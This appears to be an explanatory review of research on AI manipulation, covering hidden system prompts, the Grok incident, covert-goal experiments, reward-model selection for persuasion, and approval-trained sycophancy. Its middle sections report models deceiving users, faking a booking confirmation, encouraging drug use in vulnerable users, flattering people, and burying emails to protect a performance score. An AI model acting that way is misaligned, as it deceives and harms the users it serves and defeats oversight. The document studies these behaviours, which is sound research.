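# Manipulative AI and how far users can resist it

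## What AI manipulation is and what resisting it takes

AI manipulation is the use of an artificial intelligence system to change what people believe or do by weakening their ability to reason about it. These systems are mostly chatbots, which people now consult about money, health, politics and their private lives. A company that runs a chatbot can instruct it to favour a product or an opinion, and a developer can train the same preference into it. Users often hear that they can protect themselves by staying alert, checking the answers and rejecting whatever conflicts with their values. Experiments can test that advice, but understanding them requires some terms, starting with those for the different ways one party can influence another.

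### Five kinds of influence

Suppose Sara keeps her savings in a deposit account and asks her bank's chatbot whether to leave them there. The bank would like her to move the money into its own investment fund, which earns it fees.

A chatbot selling Sara a bank's investment fund could tell her the fund's past returns, its charges, the chance of a loss and the fact that the bank profits from the sale, then leave her to think about it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) calls this rational persuasion, which it defines as convincing people with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. If Sara has mentioned that she dreads being poor in old age, and the chatbot returns to that fear in every reply until not investing feels unbearable, it is manipulating her, even if everything it says is true.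 Manipulation is persuasion that exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that aims to create a false belief, such as telling Sara that the fund cannot lose money.

Coercion works by threat. If a bank threatens to close Sara's account unless she moves her savings, it takes away her options but leaves her reasoning intact. Nudging changes how the choice is presented. For example, the transfer form may open with the fund already ticked, though Sara can untick it.

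The boundary between nudging and manipulation is the least settled. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) places nudging outside manipulation, while El-Sayed and colleagues include default settings in their list of persuasive mechanisms that can do harm. Defenders of nudges argue that some option has to come first on any form, so choosing which one is not wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) replies that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not entitle a man to bump a rival candidate out of the door on the way to a job interview.

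The meaning of "persuasion" varies too. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. El-Sayed and colleagues use it for rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two. The wider sense suits experiments better, because someone who changes their mind after a long chat has often seen both honest and manipulative content, and nobody can say for certain which caused the change.

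Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Some say that it bypasses reason, typically by staying hidden. Others say that it tricks people into a faulty belief or emotion, or that it applies pressure short of coercion. Each account misses familiar cases. Defining manipulation as hidden influence, for example, leaves out guilt trips and nagging, which most people would call manipulation even though they are easy to notice. The disagreement matters to users because spotting a hidden influence may be enough to resist it, but a user can know that a chatbot keeps playing on her fear and still give way.

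### Harm in the process, harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is damage to a person's reasoning while they are being influenced. Outcome harm means that the person, or someone else, ends up worse off.

Honest persuasion can end badly. In one of their examples, an AI system gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and the person goes on to develop an eating disorder. Sara might weigh accurate figures, move her savings and lose money when the market falls. Manipulation can also end well. If the chatbot frightens her into the fund and it doubles in value, she is richer, but she did not really make the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a harder case, in which a friend manipulates a woman out of returning to an abusive partner she had already resolved to leave. The friend seems justified on balance, but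 an honest way of helping her would have been better, so something was wrong with the method even though the result was good.

Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm, because it tries to subvert the target's judgment, but that it causes outcome harm only if it works and the change goes against the target's interests. The claim about process harm is easier to accept as a standard for developers than as a description of what happens to a user who is unaffected by the attempt. Researchers can use the distinction to measure both propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or actions change afterwards. As Akbulut and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act, it bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so the ban might not cover a chatbot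 that scares customers into buying a fund that serves them well.

### What the user cannot see

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, using patterns learned from an enormous amount of writing. A chatbot is a language model that people use through a chat window. The company operating the chatbot can give it standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first message. The bank's system prompt might set a polite tone, rule out certain topics and include a line about persuading customers to choose the fund. Customers normally don't see the system prompt.

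Fine-tuning changes a finished model's behaviour by training it further on chosen examples or rewards. If the bank fine-tunes a model on thousands of conversations in which the fund comes out ahead, the model may favour the fund even without being instructed to, so a customer who obtained the system prompt would find no sign of the bias there.

Sara sees only the reply. The same paragraph recommending the fund could come from a model with no instruction to promote it, one whose system prompt tells it to, or one whose training biased it toward the fund. A human salesman reveals more. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) lists what a listener can normally use to judge a speaker, including who the speaker is, what he stands to gain, and how often he has been right before. A chat window offers little of this information. Citations restore some of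 it, though a fabricated reference looks just like a real one.

### Whether people are easy to fool

Sara needs what psychologists call epistemic vigilance. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from other people. Their reasoning is partly evolutionary. A speaker's interests rarely match a listener's exactly, so some speakers gain by misleading, and without protection listening would stop being worth the risk. Vigilance is compatible with trust; its opposite is blind trust. They compare it to walking down a busy street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but also track each other's paths, mostly without being aware of it, and pay closer attention when somebody looks absent-minded or aggressive.

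Some of these checks concern the source. A reliable informant must be competent (have genuine information) and benevolent (intend to share it). Other checks concern the content. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor and a friend tells you that he is 22. Medical training takes years, so you must either doubt your friend or give up your belief about Gil. This check takes little effort because it uses only the few beliefs that come to mind in understanding the sentence, but it can fail when you know little about the subject. Sara asked about the fund because she knows little about funds, so she may have no belief that conflicts with a false claim about them.

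Researchers disagree about how much protection all this gives. Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, thinks it gives a great deal. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), he argues that people reject messages that conflict with what they already believe unless the source has earned their trust or offers good arguments, and that this is why propaganda, advertising and political campaigns nearly always fail.

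According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and without a trigger the possibility of a lie does not even occur to them. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) gives an example from research. Psychologists often have an assistant pose as a fellow participant, and the real participants almost never suspect it. Levine reports in *When to believe lies* that even when experimenters openly ask people to sort truths from lies, the average score across hundreds of studies is 54 per cent, where guessing would give 50. He still considers the default sensible, since most people are honest most of the time and nobody could verify every sentence.

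Whether people automatically believe a statement seems to depend on whether its truth matters to them. In an older experiment, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal marking it true or false. When a distraction coincided with the signal, people tended to remember false statements as true, which suggested that they believed each statement first and could doubt it only afterwards. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. When other researchers used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

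Research on news seems to support Mercier. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled experiments with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. They found that people distinguish true from false headlines fairly well, and more often err by doubting true headlines than by believing false ones. But the participants were asked to rate accuracy, which is a trigger in Levine's sense, and many people already distrust the news.

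The two positions conflict less than they first appear to. Mercier is mainly talking about mass messages that contradict people's existing opinions, and Levine about conversations in which nothing prompts people to question the speaker's honesty. Sara's chat with the bank looks much more like the conversations Levine describes. Kubsch adds that Mercier's optimism does not apply to AI. A person who speaks confidently risks their reputation and faces consequences for mistakes, so their confidence is some evidence of knowledge. Training a model to give answers that readers like produces the same confident tone without those risks. This argument is theoretical, and it leaves out the bank, which has a reputation and interests even if the model has none. Sara can weigh those if she thinks of the bank as the one talking.

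### Four steps of resistance

Steering means pushing a user towards a belief or choice that someone else has picked. To resist it, Sara has to notice that the replies keep leading to the fund and infer a motive, here the bank's fees. She has to check the content, preferably against sources the bank does not control, and then act on her own judgment. That may mean leaving the money where it is, even though the conversation has made this feel foolish, or moving it because the figures hold up. The order can vary, since a wrong number she happens to recognise may make her wonder about motives in the first place. Research on lying gives decent support for inferring motives and checking content. Levine notes that people catch lies far better when they can weigh motives and plausibility and look up facts than when they judge by a speaker's manner.

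A defence can fail at any of these steps. The replies may be so smooth that Sara never questions them. She may notice the chatbot's enthusiasm but attribute it to helpfulness. She may check a claim by asking the same chatbot, which Kubsch calls self-defeating because it gives her another unverified answer to accept or reject. Or she may recognise the manipulation and still give in.

Users sometimes check an answer, doubt it, and still fail to act on the doubt. In Kubsch's example, a student asks an AI system why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. The system answers that gravity does negative work during each ascent and so dissipates some of the energy. This is wrong because gravity returns that energy on the way down, and the loss occurs when the ball deforms against the floor. A student who knows some physics may sense that the explanation does not fit but accept it because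 it uses technical vocabulary.

Because the steps depend on one another, small weaknesses compound. If each of the four steps succeeded 80 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, all four would succeed only about 41 per cent of the time. Raising the first to 95 per cent would lift the total only to about 49 per cent. These figures are invented and real steps are not independent, but a lesson that makes people better at noticing manipulation could easily leave most of their final decisions unchanged.

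Rejecting everything an AI says doesn't solve the problem either. If the fund really suits Sara, she loses money by dismissing it. How well a person balances trust and suspicion depends on age, knowledge, experience and current state of mind, which together make up what people loosely call maturity.

### How to read the numbers

The same result can look large or small depending on the unit. Many experiments ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, then compare those who talked to a chatbot with a control group who did not. Simon describes a British study with more than 42,000 participants in which the difference was about 10 points. He compares this to going from mildly opposed to beer to lukewarm about it. An average of 10 points can mean that everyone moved by 10, or that a few people moved a lot and the rest didn't move at all.

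Researchers measure changes in yes-or-no choices in percentage points. If 20 in 100 customers pick the fund without the chatbot and 30 in 100 pick it after a chat, the rise is 10 percentage points. It is also a rise of 50 per cent, which sounds much larger. In the British study, conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more effective than a single static message. At that rate, if a conversation shifted people by 10 points, a static message would shift them by about seven.

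Studies with different scales need a common unit, and the usual one is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. Cohen's *d* expresses a difference in these units:

*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

In Pfänder and Altay's analysis, the gap between ratings of true and false news had a *d* of 1.12. If the scores are bell-shaped, the average rating of true news was higher than roughly 87 per cent of the ratings of false news, compared with 50 per cent if there were no gap (a *d* of 0). The lean towards doubt was much smaller, with a *d* of 0.32, which likewise corresponds to about 63 per cent.

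A confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The method used to calculate a 95 per cent interval would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For the lean towards doubt, the interval ran from 0.24 to 0.39, so the effect is small but very unlikely to be zero. For headlines that suited the participants' own politics, the estimate was −0.20, a lean towards belief, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.01. That range includes zero, so the data don't show whether people are slightly gullible about news from their own side or even-handed.

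## How AI systems are made to manipulate

A company can make a chatbot manipulative by giving it instructions that users never see, or by training it to persuade. It can also do so by accident if it trains a model to please people and manipulation turns out to please them. These routes differ in who is responsible and where an investigator would have to look.

### Hidden instructions

Editing the system prompt is the easiest way to steer users, and it leaves the model unchanged. Whoever runs the service can edit the prompt, and so can any employee who can get access to it. Sara's bank could write the instruction in an afternoon and delete it the following week. She would see no sign of it unless the bank published its prompt or the replies revealed it.

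In May 2025, an instruction became visible in the answers of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions publicly on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May, Grok kept bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever people had asked about. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. According to SpaceDaily, when one user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the topic, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic.

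A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, since its answers can be false. But xAI confirmed that somebody had changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time to make the chatbot give a specific response on a political topic. The company called the change unauthorised. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted the change had bypassed the normal review for prompts. The company promised stricter review, a 24-hour monitoring team, and public system prompts.

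xAI did then post its prompts online, where anyone can read them. Its record is still not reassuring. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that the company had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. In July it removed another directive from the prompt after the outburst that gave NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) its title. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. An operator may therefore get something cruder than it asked for.

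People caught Grok because the steering was so clumsy that it brought up South Africa in reply to a question about baseball. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a much more careful version for the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They told a general-purpose chatbot to argue against each participant's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone), but only when the conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per session. A second model checked each insertion, and if an argument in the closing paragraph of a reply looked forced, the software deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it.

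### What a covert goal does to people

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how hidden instructions to a chatbot, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, affected 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They ran nine experiments, with one in each country for each of three topics: public policy, investment and health supplements. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject. They then made small decisions that appeared to have real consequences, such as whether to sign a petition or give up part of their bonus payment.

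Two groups learned about the subject by chatting with Gemini for at least five exchanges. In both groups, the system prompt gave Gemini a covert goal, such as getting the participant to put more money into a risky fund. For one group, the prompt also told Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other, it instead told Gemini not to invent information or deceive anyone. A control group read a set of cards rather than chatting. The cards were also one-sided, so no group received balanced information.

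The researchers looked for eight tactics:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning an out-group
- making people doubt their sources
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency

Another language model searched the policy chats for manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when the prompt ordered tactics, and in 8.8 per cent when the prompt gave only the goal. A covert goal was therefore enough to produce some manipulation, despite the instruction not to deceive. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because the judging model was 95 per cent accurate on clear examples but only 57 per cent accurate on a set chosen to include borderline ones. The gap between the two groups is more reliable than either figure.

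The next table shows how people's views changed, with percentages calculated from the study's published counts. Among people who began opposed to the position they were about to hear, "Changed sides" is the percentage who crossed the midpoint of the scale. Among those who began neutral or in favour, "Hardened" is the percentage who moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

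| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and ordered tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: hardened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: hardened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: hardened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

Ordering the chatbot to use the tactics made a statistically detectable difference in three of the six rows: hardened views about investment, and both health rows. It made no detectable difference in the policy rows, or to what people did in any of the three domains. For instance, 62 per cent of participants staked bonus money on their chosen investments after talking to the chatbot ordered to use the tactics, compared with 60 per cent after talking to the one given only a goal and 52 per cent after reading the cards.

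On health topics, the chatbot that was given only a goal strengthened fewer participants' views than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training kept it close to the supplied facts on medical subjects, and participants did find it repetitive there. The health cards may also have been unusually convincing because they were written as reviews by other users.

How often the chatbot used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how much it influenced people. The evidence is clearest in policy, the only domain where the researchers counted tactics. There, more than tripling the number of manipulative replies brought no detectable gain in influence. People moved less towards the chatbot's position in chats that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more in chats that maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are correlations. Appeals to fear may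 backfire, or the model may use them when someone is already resisting.

In most of these comparisons, a prompt that merely stated a goal worked as well as one full of orders to manipulate. Such a prompt looks innocent, which makes manipulation harder to catch by reading system prompts. Results also differed between India and Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to act, although their views hardened less often. The stakes were small throughout because research ethics rule out doing participants real harm.

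### Training a model to persuade

A developer who wants more than a prompt can deliver needs a way to score persuasion automatically. The usual tool is a reward model, a second model that reads a reply and gives it a number. In ordinary chatbot development the number stands for human approval. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one, and the developer adjusts the reward model until its scores predict their picks. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the standard form (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that uses these scores):

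probability that people prefer reply A to reply B = *F*(score of A − score of B)

*F* is a curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability. The most common choice, the logistic curve, gives 50 per cent for equal scores and 73 per cent for a lead of one point.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, built a reward model that scores replies by how persuasive they are instead of how much people approve of them. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. In most conversations, the model had instructions to persuade the participant of a set position. To build the reward model, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict, at any point in a chat, how far a given reply would shift the person's opinion. They then had the persuading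 model write 12 candidate replies at every turn, or 20 in the last experiment, and showed the participant only the one the reward model scored highest.

Selection of this kind makes rare replies common. If 5 per cent of a model's replies contain an unusually effective argument, the chance that at least one of 12 candidates contains such an argument is 46 per cent, and with 20 candidates it is 64 per cent. Selection doesn't change the persuading model, so someone who examined the model and its system prompt would find nothing odd. The steering happens in a separate program, which discards the other candidates so that the user sees only one reply.

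Training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, but the gains depended on the model. For two versions of Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model, selection added 2.3 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. The smaller version went from about 6 points of persuasion to about 9, which made it about as persuasive as a 2024 release of GPT-4o. Anyone with a modest budget and some data on what persuades people can therefore use this method, not only the big AI companies. For commercial models the average gain was only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues think this is because these models write more uniform candidates, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They also tried changing the Llama models themselves by fine-tuning them on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this produced no detectable gain.

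The best instruction made the models up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Several better-known techniques, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. On these figures, an operator using a commercial model would gain more from one well-chosen line in the system prompt than from building a reward model.

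Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Prompting the March 2025 release of GPT-4o for facts and evidence lowered its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent. The same prompt lowered the share for OpenAI's larger GPT-4.5 from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 in another. Selection by the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about two percentage points. OpenAI's own training made the March 2025 release of GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 release and lowered its share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points. Outsiders cannot see what OpenAI changed between the two releases, and users would have known both as GPT-4o.

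The false claims do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more convincing. It is more likely that a model making many claims runs short of true ones. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the chatbot made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30 per cent of them were inaccurate. Relevant and accurate facts would count as rational persuasion, even if somebody else had chosen the conclusion. But a conversation with that many errors misrepresents the evidence, which moves it towards manipulation whether or not anyone intended to mislead.

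Commercial competition could also produce manipulative AI, even if developers have no political aims. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes models trained to win over simulated customers, voters and social media audiences. Small gains in success came with sharp increases in deception and disinformation, because the training rewarded success and deception was one way to achieve it.

### Manipulation that nobody ordered

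Many developers train chatbots on user approval, often through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside a reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The model writes several responses to a message, and the developer scores each one using reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The developer then updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and repeats the cycle many times.

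A thumbs-up shows that an answer pleased the user, but not why. The answer may have been right. It may also have flattered the user, hidden a mistake or endorsed a bad plan the user already favoured. Training reinforces whatever behaviour preceded the approval, so flattery and concealment become more common along with good answers. Developers decide how much approval counts, but they can produce a manipulative system without intending to or even knowing they have.

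How far this goes depends on how hard the developer pushes. In the standard mathematical account, training reweights the replies that the model would have given anyway:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × *e*^(β × reward)

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* uses β for optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training favours replies that earn more reward. Suppose a model flatters in 10 per cent of its replies and is candid in the rest, and flattery earns one point more reward. Training then multiplies the odds of flattery by *e*^β, where *e* is about 2.718. Flattery rises to 23 per cent of replies when β is 1, 69 per cent when it is 3, and 94 per cent when it is 5. These numbers are invented, but they show how a slight preference among users can become the model's normal behaviour.

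Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of such training. They took a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to be safe and rewarded it for thumbs-ups from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and got an error that users could not see. Users tended to react badly when they heard about the error, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs, and approved if it encouraged the urges. It learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

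Most real users would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers made the approving users rare. They described a small share of the simulated patients as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Only the first group approved of harmful encouragement. Even when that group made up only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. A model that can tell the two groups apart from what they write gets the most reward this way, because it would lose the approval of the 2 per cent if it encouraged no one and of the 98 per cent if it encouraged everyone.

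Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to detect. The trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests contain nothing resembling a gullible patient. An independent user who tried the chatbot for a friend would have got sensible answers and reassured the friend.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. When they mixed in ordinary safety training data, up to three quarters of the total, the harm barely fell, although scores on the standard tests improved. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped and stopped the lies in the booking task. But the chatbot then learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go in such weather. Such a question gives users nothing to check, unlike a false booking confirmation,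 which they can eventually discover.

The experiment used simulated users and models that are small by current standards. In one setting, users rated the chatbot well after acting on its harmful advice, which the researchers call unrealistic. The experiment shows what training on approval can do, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in commercial products. A later study, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), reproduced the targeting and compared it with training in which the model cannot tell what kind of user it is facing. The study describes this inability as normal when developers train chatbots to be empathetic. Theory predicts that the model then settles on an average across all users, so a standard loosened by some users would also apply to the rest.

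OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, using a benign hidden instruction as the quickest repair for a fault in training. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

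OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked like an improvement, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's account is its own early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the thumbs data, but it fits the simulation results.

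Automated tests of the updated model's behaviour looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version, as they would if it flattered them. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' reactions were positive. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so ChatGPT users that weekend could detect the change only from their conversations.

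### How often current models manipulate

Google DeepMind (2026) has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to the framework it uses to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. A model's tendency to manipulate is hard to measure because it depends on what the model has been asked to do. In Akbulut and colleagues' additional tests with simulated participants, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 22.3 per cent of replies when it had a covert goal, and in 1.9 per cent when it was told only to help the person decide.

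In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing a financial product or confiding in a chatbot about a personal problem. A judging model scored each four-turn conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, for a maximum of 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro and three Chinese models (Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) averaged above 30. Flattery was among the most common strategies. Flat denial of facts never appeared in the 13,000 conversations, perhaps because ordinary safety training penalizes it. The models instead used vagueness and slanted framing, which are harder for a user to object to.

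Those four models are also among the most capable of the 13, but high ability does not always come with a high manipulation score. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranked near the top for general ability and scored much lower for manipulation. When Yue and colleagues added instructions to push users towards a particular option or make them more dependent, DeepSeek-V3.2 shifted towards emotional blackmail and fostering dependence. Instructions to respect users' autonomy reduced both. GPT-5.4 changed little with either set of instructions. However, an older OpenAI model both played the user and acted as judge, which may have favoured GPT-5.4. Every scenario also gave the assistant an objective that the simulated user could not see, so the scores do not show how the models behave without one.

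A model's good record on one task guarantees little about how much it will manipulate on another, so users cannot rely on that record to choose an honest model. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six models by how much they manipulated in each of several tasks, including bargaining, debating and selling. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, on a scale where 1 means two rankings match, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. Each comparison is rough because it covers only six models.

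The cause of the manipulation also varied. In sales, the quality of the product mattered most, and the wording of the prompt mattered less. Models gave more misleading answers about defective goods, where the truth would have lost the sale. In a game about contributing to a shared pool of money, the wording mattered most. A chatbot selling Sara a fund would therefore be more likely to mislead her if the fund were bad.

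One of the tasks resembles the covert instructions an employer or operator might give. An assistant sorted 20 emails for a product manager. Its system prompt said that the company was attracting attention over a topic such as billing complaints, and that messages about it would count against the assistant's performance. When the prompt openly permitted manipulation, Zaman and colleagues found that four of the six models buried those messages at a rate more than 25 percentage points higher than other important ones. Anthropic's Claude almost never buried them under any version of the prompt. The product manager could not have noticed, because a missing email looks the same as one that nobody sent. Newer models have since replaced many of those in these tests, and an operator can switch models as easily as it can rewrite a prompt.

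## How a chatbot changes what people believe and do

A chatbot can influence a user by supplying more information than she can evaluate, by selecting or inventing facts, by appealing to her emotions, or by using what it has stored about her. Users also argue back less when they think they are talking to a machine, which makes them easier to influence. Each of these calls for a different defence. Looking up a claim may expose an invented statistic, but it does little against thirty true statements that all favour the same conclusion, and it does not help when the chatbot makes the user feel guilty.

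### More claims than a person can make

The best evidence on sheer volume comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared chatbots with people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

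The researchers recruited random members of the public and three groups of skilled human persuaders. Two of these groups were 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The third was 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters chose which policies to argue for and had about eight hours of paid research time. Only the skilled groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

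The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Number of people | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI (six models) | – | about 13 |

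In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, meant to close the gap in persuasiveness between them and the AI that had beaten them. The coaching tool let them practise against that AI and showed them how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

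Limiting the AI's speed and length worked much better. An unrestricted model wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The restriction cut the number of checkable claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. Participants' ratings of their partner fit this explanation. They rated the slowed AI about 12 points out of 100 lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they felt they had learned, but only six or seven points lower on how well it understood them and how enjoyable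 it was.

The number of claims probably doesn't fully explain persuasion, though. The published figures imply that the coached debaters made only about five checkable claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made twelve. Either each of their claims was more persuasive or they also persuaded people by other means. The restriction also changed length, speed and content together, so nobody can tell which mattered most.

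It is also unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without really assessing the claims. This last possibility is the most worrying for users, because anyone with a fast enough text generator can exploit that mental shortcut.

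Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A single chat therefore seems to have only a small lasting effect. Repeated chats might have a larger one, although the eight-week field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found little effect from arguments slipped into everyday use.

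The contest also favored the chatbots in some ways. It took place entirely in writing and between strangers, and people were paid to stay for a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Human persuaders may do better in speech, or with people who already know and trust them.

### True, false and selective facts

Claims in the contest apparently did not have to be true to persuade. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and participants whose partner had said more false things were hardly any more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05).

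*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it, and the participant rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Fact-checking classed 91 per cent of the theories as false, so a chatbot arguing for a theory was nearly always misleading the participant.

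| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

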